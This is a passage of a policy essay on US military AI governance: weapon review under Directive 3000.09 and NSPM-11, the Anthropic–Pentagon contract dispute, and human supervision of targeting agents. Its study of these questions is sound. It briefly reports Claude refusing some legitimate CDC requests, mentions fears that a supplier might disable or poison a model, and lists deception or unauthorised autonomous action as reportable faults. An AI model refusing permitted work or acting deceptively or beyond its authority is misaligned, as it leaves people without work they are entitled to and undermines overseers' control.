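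Only testing would reveal that, and testing is slow. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, observe that it can take longer than the supplier needs to produce the next version. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the standard is no more than one wrong target in 1,000. Even if the testers see no errors at all, they need about 3,000 independent trials to be 95 per cent confident that the model meets it, since

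$$0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$$

If the engineers retrain the model every week, the testers need to run thousands of trials a week. Repeating last month's trials would confirm that the model can still do what it could before, but would show little about how it handles trailers.

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon whose software changes after initial operational testing must be tested again to check that it has kept its critical safety features. It needs a new senior review only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Nobody has defined "substantially", and the service that wants the change must request the review itself. According to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, the ICRC holds that the legal duty to review a weapon is continuous and that a modification affecting the weapon's use triggers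 another review.

Reviewers could avoid many of these arguments by setting the limits when they first approve a system. Retraining within those limits would then need only automated tests and a record of the results. A new review should follow if:

- the system gets a new kind of target, or goes somewhere the tests did not represent;
- the supplier replaces the model, or retraining makes it worse at recognising civilians or protected buildings;
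- an agent gains a new database or tool, or permission to do something it previously had to ask about;
- the enemy adopts a countermeasure that the tests left out;
- the system makes a serious mistake that the tests gave no reason to expect.

A change to an agent's tools is easy to overlook because the model stays the same. Connecting the clinic agent to an old database might have taken an afternoon, but it mattered more than most retraining would. Someone outside the program office should decide whether a change crosses a limit, because the program office has a schedule to meet.

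Wood and Hamilton would rather make review continuous. They want armed forces to place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to advise them on request. That could save a lot of rework, because an adviser might notice that the summary page lacks a date while the page is still being designed. But a firm could ignore the advice, and an adviser who has spent a year helping to design a weapon is the wrong person to give it final approval.

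### NSPM-11 and the overdue update

On 5 June, President Trump signed NSPM-11, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), which orders changes to Directive 3000.09. The memorandum's policy has four pillars. "Adoption" means removing unnecessary barriers and getting the most advanced models to staff without delay, and "adaptation" means using commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers. "Assurance" requires that systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, that agencies test them, and that suppliers be unable to disable them. "Accountability" covers the civil-liberties duties already described and a ban on ideological bias.

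The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". That is a loose standard for a weapon. If an autonomous drone bombed the wrong convoy, its operators would meet this standard by grounding the fleet that evening. Directive 3000.09 is stricter about operator-supervised weapons, whose operators must be able to stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. If the update replaced that wording with the memorandum's, it would weaken supervision, even though the new text might sound as firm.

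The White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and ordered a review every year after that. Annual review seems sensible. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be out of date within six months.

As of early December 2026, no updated directive appears to be public, so the 2023 text remains the public rule. Wood and Hamilton, writing almost three weeks after the deadline, still treated that text as current, and Vincent's report of 2 December on the planned Autonomous Warfare Command mentions no new version. The department could have finished an update without releasing it, but the congressional defence committees should then know, because the law requires the secretary to notify them of any change within 30 days.

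The department has sped up approvals for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 28 September that tells reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. The memo also calls for a single process to cut the time for authorising tested systems from months to days or weeks. A version dated 5 November, described in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), requires officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force. Completed legal reviews now reach the department's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser. The new version also drops a sentence about coordinating a "fielding review" with a deputy general counsel, perhaps only because it removes references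 to that lawyer's post.

These memos don't amend Directive 3000.09, but many counter-drone weapons would qualify for its defensive exemptions, so safety and legal reviews are the main checks on them. A rejection by a reviewer now triggers a report to the task force that wants the weapon, while Vincent mentions no equivalent report for hasty approvals.

### The case for speed and Gallego's objections

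Supporters of faster approval point to Ukraine, where both sides continually alter their drones and an advantage may not last long. Meier wants military lawyers at lower levels to conduct weapons reviews, because the Pentagon's central process can't keep up with soldiers who modify drones at the front. McKee and Colclough similarly suggest local preliminary reviews, more authority for regional headquarters, and a fast-track board for urgent cases. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that Russia is already learning from its use of autonomous weapons, so "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture".

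Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, set out the opposing case in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after NSPM-11. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that American forces depend on other countries for bases and permission to fly over their territory, and could lose both after a bad accident. An enemy who understood this might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing one. He asked whether the department had studied that possibility, whether it briefs allies on autonomous weapons in their territory, and who handles civilian harm in its autonomous-weapons group. He requested answers by 26 June and had received none when NOTUS spoke to him shortly after he sent the letter.

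Horowitz told the same outlet that he was less worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. It surely does, but a commander under attack may accept a failure rate that nearby villagers, who have no say in the review, would not.

The argument for speed is strongest for updates that restore something a weapon could already do, such as recognising a tank covered in tyres. A local lawyer with good test results could handle many of those updates, as long as someone outside the unit can overrule her. The argument is weaker for the first approval of a new autonomous weapon for attack. As Wood and Hamilton concede, cutting bureaucracy does not make machine learning easier to test. Skipping three signatures might save some weeks, but the 3,000 trials would still take as long as before.

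### Three systems under the definitions

The directive's definitions determine whether a system gets senior review, and they work less well for software than for missiles. Three hypothetical systems show how clear the definitions are in different cases.

| System and use | Category in the 2023 text | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition; an operator selects one truck on a screen | Semi-autonomous | No |
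| Loitering munition; it searches an area for any radar of one model | Autonomous | Yes |
| Agent that ranks buildings for an officer to approve | Probably not a weapon system | No |
| Agent that sends its chosen targets straight to armed drones | Autonomous, if officials treat agent and drones as one system | Yes, on that reading |
| Drone swarm sent against one formation of tanks | Semi-autonomous | No |
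| Drone swarm hunting for those tanks after they scatter | Unclear | Disputed |
| Supervised drone swarm protecting a crewed ship from incoming drones | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |

A loitering munition, such as Israel's Harpy, circles until it has a target to attack. It is semi-autonomous if an operator selects a particular truck as the target, even if the munition steers itself for the last kilometre. It is autonomous if it searches for any radar of a certain model, because the directive does not accept a type of equipment as a "specific target group".

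A munition that can attack either under an operator's control or autonomously needs review if anyone intends to use the autonomous mode. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which the company has marketed as able to complete a mission with an operator only supervising. In 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that the operator still made the final decision to attack. Such a drone could avoid senior review if the stated intention is to leave that decision to the operator, even though its software can attack without one. Commanders must get approval before using it autonomously, but they might be able to switch modes by changing one menu setting.

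The target-recommending agent is the easiest to field without senior review. Under the directive, software can find and prioritise targets for a semi-autonomous weapon as long as an operator keeps control over which ones to attack. The directive sets no minimum time for that decision and doesn't list what the operator must see. A loitering munition that destroys one truck could need three senior officials' signatures, but an agent that ranks buildings could not, even though it might influence hundreds of strikes. A lawyer might still have to review the agent, since Article 36 covers any "means or method of warfare" as well as weapons. States have no settled test for when software qualifies, and *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) looks for criteria in reviews of cyber weapons.

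But if the agent sends targets directly to armed drones, the agent and drones together form an autonomous weapon under the directive's wording. The directive defines an operator as a person, so a target picked by software is not "selected by an operator". The risk is that officials will review the drone alone, note that it only attacks targets it receives, and call it semi-autonomous.

In an example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which counts as a specific target group. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the drones may search for them one by one. On a strict reading, they may do so only if they can tell those tanks from others. Otherwise they are selecting targets by type, which nobody approved, and they should request the operator's approval or break off the attack. Heavy jamming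 would block the request, so a swarm that would keep searching anyway needs senior review before it takes off.

Just Security proposes keeping the existing categories but clarifying in the update how narrow a target group must be and how to categorize AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. Bondar and Mande propose a bigger change, which is to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent, in a munition or in the software commanding one, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would make it harder to review a drone without also reviewing the software that directs it.

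It would still not cover the agent that ranks buildings, because an officer approves each strike. Bondar and Mande also say that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which is much broader than their definition. Read literally, that would include software that schedules fuel deliveries to a bomber base, and three senior officials could not review all such software.

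A lighter approval for targeting software would be more practical. It could require a service to test the agent on outdated and contradictory records, show operators the age of the evidence, and name the official who accepted the results. It would also address a gap in Directive 3000.09, which was written for weapons. In his first question to Hegseth, Gallego asked about friendly fire from AI targeting recommendations as well as from weapons.

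## Conditions in contracts with AI suppliers

The military can buy an agent that ranks buildings for an officer as ordinary software, without the senior review that a new attack drone needs. The contract is then one of the few places to set conditions on the agent. Most contract conditions bind the supplier, which can lose money by breaking them. AI companies also license their models on terms that restrict the customer, and in 2026 two such restrictions led to a public fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

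### What a contract can require

Compliance is hard to check on a classified network, where suppliers usually can't see what happens. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Anthropic's model for national security customers. After handing over the model, Anthropic can't read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the tool can't block anything. The usage policy is therefore "a purely contractual limit".

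The examples in the table are hypothetical. The last column assumes a model that the Pentagon runs in the same way as Claude Gov.

| Condition | Example | Who can check it on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | No tracking of citizens without a warrant | The department; the supplier has to take its word |
| Technical safeguards | The model refuses certain requests | The department and its cloud providers, by testing the model before use |
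| Access to logs | The department keeps prompts and outputs for five years | The department's own inspectors, and outsiders only if the contract admits them |
| Notice of model changes | The supplier lists known changes before delivering a new version | The department can test the new version, but only the supplier knows how it trained it |
| Incident reporting | The supplier reports a newly found fault within days | The supplier for faults it finds in its own laboratories; the department for failures in operations |
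| Suspension and termination | Either side may end supply | Both sides, though only the department can confirm that it has deleted the model |

The supplier can check almost none of the department's promises, though the department can check much of what the supplier promises. A contract could let someone with clearance, such as an inspector general, sample the logs and tell both sides whether the department had kept to the limits, without revealing any secrets to the supplier.

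Notice of changes is fairly easy to enforce for a model like Claude, which stays the same once installed. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new version, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. They may have to test it quickly, because the Department of War (2026) demanded the latest models within 30 days of their public release in its AI strategy of 9 January and made this "a primary procurement criterion".

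### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance while those restrictions were in force, and in July 2025 it also signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

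That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction. In the January strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

On 24 February Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

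Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that wider ban.

The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo in which Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him "we are very close here".

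### Two designations and two rulings

Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had used two laws against it. Its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes a designation under section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the Pentagon's sensitive systems, from another under section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The 2018 law is easier to apply to an American company because it concerns sabotage or manipulation by "any person", whereas section 3252 concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary".

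The ban under section 3252 was narrower than Hegseth's announcement suggested. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the Justice Department told the California court that the ban would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a national security system. That is odd if the government feared sabotage, because a compromised model could put flaws into the software it wrote.

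In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Lin found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond first. She read section 3252 as aimed at covert sabotage and held that it does not cover a company openly insisting on contract terms. She also noted that the government had changed its account of the risk. In March, Michael swore that Anthropic might well shut off Claude during an operation, but by the summer the government's lawyers argued that the company might "poison" a future update. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

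The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the 2018 law and was more deferential from the start. It first refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing continued use of Claude as a security risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

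On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided on the request by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court grants a rehearing, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under the 2018 law, even though Lin has struck down the designation under section 3252.

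### Who should decide what is lawful

The government's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters elect the president and Congress can question the defence secretary, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. If every supplier wrote its own list of forbidden uses, a commander might have to plan an operation around the opinions of a dozen companies. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December 2025 meeting to call them "in real time" if it needed an exception, an arrangement no armed force could sensibly accept. Amodei agreed with part of the argument, writing that the department, "not private companies", makes military decisions.

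The government also argues that a supplier able to disable a system, or to hide restrictions in it, could do so in wartime. Lawfare describes the government's concern about undisclosed guardrails in Anthropic's products. Models sometimes refuse legitimate work. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A refusal during an air raid would be much worse. But that risk is a reason to test every supplier's models, and the government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

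Anthropic argued that the law has gaps because AI changes what is possible with surveillance, in Amodei's words, "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, American agencies can buy phone-location records from data brokers. An analyst might need days to reconstruct one person's movements from them, whereas an agent could do the same for a whole city. Every purchase and query might be lawful even if Congress had never considered the result.

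The company also argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. The company trained Claude, so this was a claim about its own product. A parachute maker that warns that its parachutes fail below 200 metres isn't taking over the army's planning. The department could run its own tests and prove the company wrong, but it would be strange to treat the warning as hostile.

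"Any lawful use" is also a looser limit than it sounds, because the Pentagon writes some of the rules it must follow. Congress passes the statutes, but the Pentagon can revise Directive 3000.09 by itself, and its lawyers interpret both. The directive already allows autonomous weapons that pass the required reviews.

A new law is the best remedy for a gap in the law, since a company can drop its restrictions whenever it likes. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June, would largely forbid the Pentagon to use AI to compile dossiers on Americans in the United States. It would also ban autonomous weapons, with exceptions mainly for defence. Until Congress passes something similar, a restriction that both sides can read before the sale does commanders little harm, because they can buy elsewhere. Bloomberg's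 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer made this point to the appeals judges in May. Hegseth had told the company that he had "many other vendors to choose from".

### What other suppliers accept

OpenAI announced a Pentagon agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic and then published extracts, which allow the models to be used for all lawful purposes. The department also agreed not to let the models direct autonomous weapons independently where law or policy requires human control, and an amendment in March ruled out intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. The weapons clause adds little, because it would loosen automatically if the Pentagon loosened its policy. OpenAI's technical conditions could matter more. It said it would supply the models only through the cloud, run its own safety software and keep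 cleared staff involved, which might let it notice a breach that Anthropic could not. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the agreed "safety layer" as "safety theater", though he was describing a competitor.

In February 2025 Google deleted two pledges from its published principles, one against weapons and one against surveillance that violates international norms. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids military use, but in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors. Because anyone can download the models, Meta has no practical way to see what those agencies and contractors do with them. Axios reported in February 2026 that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work.

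| Supplier | Public position on military use | Limits beyond existing law and policy |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most national security work allowed | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans |
| OpenAI | All lawful purposes | Few on weapons; a ban on intentional domestic surveillance; its own technical safeguards |
| Google | Earlier pledges on weapons and surveillance withdrawn | None left in those pledges |
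| Meta | Exception for US national security agencies | None specific to the two disputed uses |
| xAI | All lawful uses, according to Axios | None reported |

A company's general policy may differ from its classified contract, so these positions are not fully comparable. But they show that suppliers' restrictions offer little protection when the customer can choose among several companies.

### NSPM-11's rules for suppliers

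In June the White House turned the government's security argument into policy through NSPM-11. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) interprets the memorandum partly as an attempt to prevent another dispute like Anthropic's. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or prevent its use. They must also ensure that no company can make material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

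The ban on secret changes helps accountability, because an investigator needs to know which version of a model produced a recommendation. The ban on disabling systems is harder to judge. Claude Gov, as Lin's order describes it, would already comply, but a company that runs its model through the cloud with its own safety software might not, because blocking a forbidden request also prevents a use of the model. The memorandum could rule out the only kind of safeguard a supplier can enforce.

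It also means a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't switch the system off and has to persuade the department to act. That restriction is probably right for software in use during a battle. But the contract should name an official who must answer the supplier's warning within a day or so, and record the reasons if the system stays in use.

NSPM-11 also orders agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This requirement also covers subcontractors. Agencies may terminate for default, which treats the company as having broken the contract, or for convenience, which requires no fault. An agency head can grant a waiver of up to one year where national security requires it, but must report it in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

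Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, but the text is less clear. A contract clause limiting use can't stop a model from running, although an official might argue that the threat of a lawsuit can "prevent use". The memorandum also prohibits unlawful surveillance, so a company that knowingly helped with it could also lose its contract, though an agency that had ordered the surveillance would be unlikely to enforce the prohibition against the company.

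### Whether agencies can assess what they buy

A buyer that can't test an agent will struggle to enforce any promise about its accuracy. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, covering 44 contracts and agreements from 2018 to 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that officials at all four agencies and the Commerce Department lacked access to data scientists, software engineers and other experts. They also had trouble defining what they needed and deciding how to test it. GAO did not choose a representative sample, so its findings don't establish how common these problems are.

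Maven is the clearest example for targeting. The Pentagon first funded the software, which later helped strike thousands of targets, without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities quickly. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs part of the program, told GAO that they therefore could not hold suppliers accountable for their weekly deliverables. The agency is now adding performance measures before it awards follow-on contracts.

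Officials at the disaster agency FEMA used an existing contract to meet a deadline, then found that they could not make the supplier test its product after the award. The Pentagon used a flexible procedure outside the normal purchasing regulations for its four $200 million agreements with AI companies in July 2025. GAO had earlier found that such agreements risk reducing accountability and transparency because officials have to decide for themselves which protections to include.

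Some buyers have rejected suppliers' terms. The Army, for example, turned down a proposed licence for targeting software on its new infantry vehicles that would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle, or more than $500 million in total, each year. Error rates are harder for buyers to assess than prices. Officials at the government's standards institute told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI don't yet exist.

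None of the four agencies was systematically collecting lessons from its purchases. An officer who had learned to demand test data from one supplier had no regular way to tell the next buyer. GAO recommended that each agency require systematic collection of these lessons, and all four agreed.

### What a supplier still has to answer for

A supplier that cannot see how its customer uses a model can't fairly be held responsible for each use. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. A supplier can still be held responsible for what it knew and disclosed about how it tested the model, which tasks the model did badly, and what faults it found later. If Anthropic had kept quiet about Claude's unreliability in autonomous warfare, it would share the blame for a resulting disaster.

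Gillibrand's bill would make some of this disclosure compulsory. Contracts would require developers of the most important models to report stolen models, tampering with training data and similar security breaches within 72 hours. They would have seven days to report previously undisclosed serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised autonomous action. The department would have to notify Congress within seven days of receiving a report or discovering an incident itself. The department's duty matters on classified networks, where a supplier may never hear that its agent has failed.

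Suppliers also need to be able to question how their AI is used. One of Michael's grounds for the designation was that an Anthropic executive had questioned, to another contractor, the use of Claude in a military operation. Anthropic took no action to stop the use, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. Lin found no reason in this to suspect sabotage, but other companies may still conclude that it is safer not to ask.

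Congress can question suppliers directly, but an executive order of 20 November makes that harder. Crowell & Moring report that contractors must "immediately" tell the White House and the contracting agency about congressional requests concerning their work with the executive branch. They must also withhold any communications that officials decide are protected by executive privilege. A committee investigating a faulty agent could still ask its developer what warnings the Pentagon had received, but the Pentagon would know about the request and could try to block the answer.

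## Human supervision at machine speed

Armed forces usually respond to worries about AI agents by promising that a person will supervise them. According to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, witnesses told Congress on 16 September that a person's approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. Whether it is enough depends largely on how long that person has to decide and how readily people accept a machine's answer.

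### What the standards require

States describe the human role in different words. According to The Cove, 42 of them called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, which requires that people understand a system's use of force and be able to direct it. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which a commander can exercise when deploying a weapon, without approving each attack. Britain combines the two ideas in its doctrine, promising meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", which can vary with the weapon and the setting. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care, and clear human responsibility.

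The Cove calls the American, British and NATO versions "siblings" because they are all based on the same law. A commander must still distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, and lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have done.

The standards differ more when time is short. If an officer has twenty seconds to approve a strike on a building, meaningful human control is probably missing, since hardly anyone can understand a target file that fast. Under the American wording, an official could argue that a senior commander exercised the necessary judgement earlier, when approving the whole procedure. Under the British wording, the answer depends on whether twenty seconds suits the context, which the ministry decides for itself. All of these standards are so loosely worded that an inspector would struggle to prove a breach from the text alone.

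### Tracking and tracing

Two philosophers, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, tried to make "meaningful" more exact in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They borrowed from a theory of free will in which people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. They proposed two conditions for a machine:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in the place where it operates.
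- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand what it is capable of, and can understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

Tracking doesn't require a person to intervene. A ship's gun that reliably holds fire when an airliner crosses its range is tracking one of its crew's reasons, even if nobody is watching the screen. An officer who approves every target may have less control than that crew if the agent proposing the targets can't detect that a barracks has become a clinic.

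In the earlier example of the outdated target file, tracking failed because the agent could not treat an entry's age as a reason to stop. Tracing was also doubtful, because nobody was well placed to combine what the separate offices knew.

Testers could check tracking by changing one fact at a time. They might give an agent two files that are identical except that one includes a notice that a hospital has opened, and see whether its recommendations differ. This would test only the reasons the testers had thought of. The conditions also don't settle whose reasons should prevail when people disagree, for example when a commander wants to destroy a bridge at noon and his legal adviser wants to wait until the traffic has gone.

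### Whether a supervisor can intervene in time

A person on the loop can stop an action only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{irreversible}}$$

where the right-hand side is the time from the start of the action until nobody can undo it. Suppose a drone needs 30 seconds to reach a vehicle it has chosen. Its supervisor takes 8 seconds to notice the alert and 12 to study the image, and the order to break off takes another 3 to arrive. That makes 23 seconds, which is just fast enough.

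If a second drone chooses a vehicle at the same moment, the supervisor can't start on its image until 20 seconds have passed and decides after 32, which is too late. A supervisor who can manage one drone may therefore be too slow to manage two. Jamming can also stop even a prompt order from arriving.

*Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* raises the same problem for fighter pilots who would direct drones while flying their own aircraft. If a drone's software quickly produced a list of targets, the pilot might overlook a civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat. The article also cites research showing that AI-enabled weapons already leave some of their controllers feeling outpaced and overwhelmed.

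In surveillance, a supervisor may have no time to intervene once a search starts, because the search itself intrudes on someone's privacy. To prevent that intrusion, a supervisor has to review the search before the agent runs it.

Having enough time also doesn't help if the screen is misleading, as it was for the crews of the Patriot batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

### Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day

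When a person must approve each target, nothing irreversible happens until they do, but the queue of targets awaiting approval puts pressure on them to decide quickly. *Newsweek* reported in November 2026 that Maven had helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war with Iran. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite reporting that Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. They also write that before the war with Iran, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with twenty people to perform about as well as a targeting cell of more than two thousand had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

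The table shows the work involved in reviewing 1,000 targets within one day.

| Time spent on each target | Total reviewer-hours | People working at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | Under 6 | Fewer than one |
| 2 minutes | 33 | Between one and two |
| 10 minutes | 167 | Seven |
| 1 hour | 1,000 | 42 |
| 16 hours | 16,000 | 667 |

These figures are not estimates of how long anyone spent reviewing targets in the Iran war. Staff may have reviewed many targets days or months before the strikes.

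Giving each target a ten-minute review would have been feasible, since keeping seven reviewers on duty at all times takes 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Over the whole campaign, the Pentagon credited Maven with helping on 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 342 a day, which would have required fewer than three reviewers at a time on average. If reviewers had less than ten minutes per target, a shortage of staff would not justify it.

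But ten minutes is only enough time to check a file. In The Cove's scenario, an ally's analysts have spent sixteen hours establishing the pattern of activity around a target before the officer sees it. Repeating that work for every target would occupy hundreds of people, even with only one analyst on each. Much of the reduction from two thousand staff to twenty presumably comes from not doing such work manually. Some of those two thousand might have noticed that a building had changed hands.

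Errors that survive review are easy to estimate if the rates are known. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10 per cent of the 1,000 targets are wrong and that reviewers catch half of the mistakes. Then

$$1{,}000 \times 0.10 \times (1 - 0.50) = 50$$

wrong targets pass. If reviewers in a hurry catch only a tenth, 90 pass.

Improving the software should help, but perhaps by less than expected. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of research which found that people wrongly trust automation more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 targets, 10 per cent of them wrong, and reviewers catch half the mistakes, so that 50 wrong targets pass. If a better agent halved the error rate but its reviewers relaxed and caught only a fifth of the mistakes, 40 would still pass.

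### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation of hurried review concerns Lavender, the Israeli software that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call published a report by Yuval Abraham, who had interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people and about 10 per cent of its identifications were mistaken, which would mean up to 3,700 people wrongly marked. Some officers reportedly spent around twenty seconds on a name, mostly to check that the person was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

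The Israeli army rejected the figures as "baseless in fact". It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said its systems assist human analysts without replacing them. JUSTICE (2026), a legal magazine, describes a "target room" where legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets, and says only a military commander can decide to use force. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim about seconds was probably wrong. Citing later reporting by *The Washington Post*, they attribute the results to the confidence levels Israeli commanders chose to accept.

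Both accounts could be partly true. An intelligence officer might have spent twenty seconds confirming that a man belonged to Hamas, and staff in a target room might then have spent much longer reviewing the strike. Their lawyers could have carefully examined the building and the likely civilian deaths while relying on the hurried identification. Time-stamped approvals would show who checked what, but the army hasn't published them.

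Some of the harm had little to do with review times. The NZ Herald quotes Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, as saying that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, put the number in the Gaza war at about 15 for one low-level Hamas member. The army says its assessments follow the law of armed conflict. If the testimony is right, people set that limit, and a reviewer with an hour for each target would still have approved strikes within it.

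### Experiments on following a machine's advice

"Automation bias" is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should make people doubt it, while "algorithm aversion" is the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Military guidance focuses mostly on automation bias, but recent experiments on soldiers have also found a fair amount of algorithm aversion.

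Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, and Lauren Kahn ran the largest public experiment. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), they asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

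Participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

The pattern is plausible, but these rates combine good changes of answer with bad ones. Participants had also identified only 2.65 of five practice aircraft correctly on average, barely better than chance, so they had little to lose by taking advice.

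In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the survey group. The total number of rounds appears to include those in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for practice scores and other differences, the estimates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the survey group.

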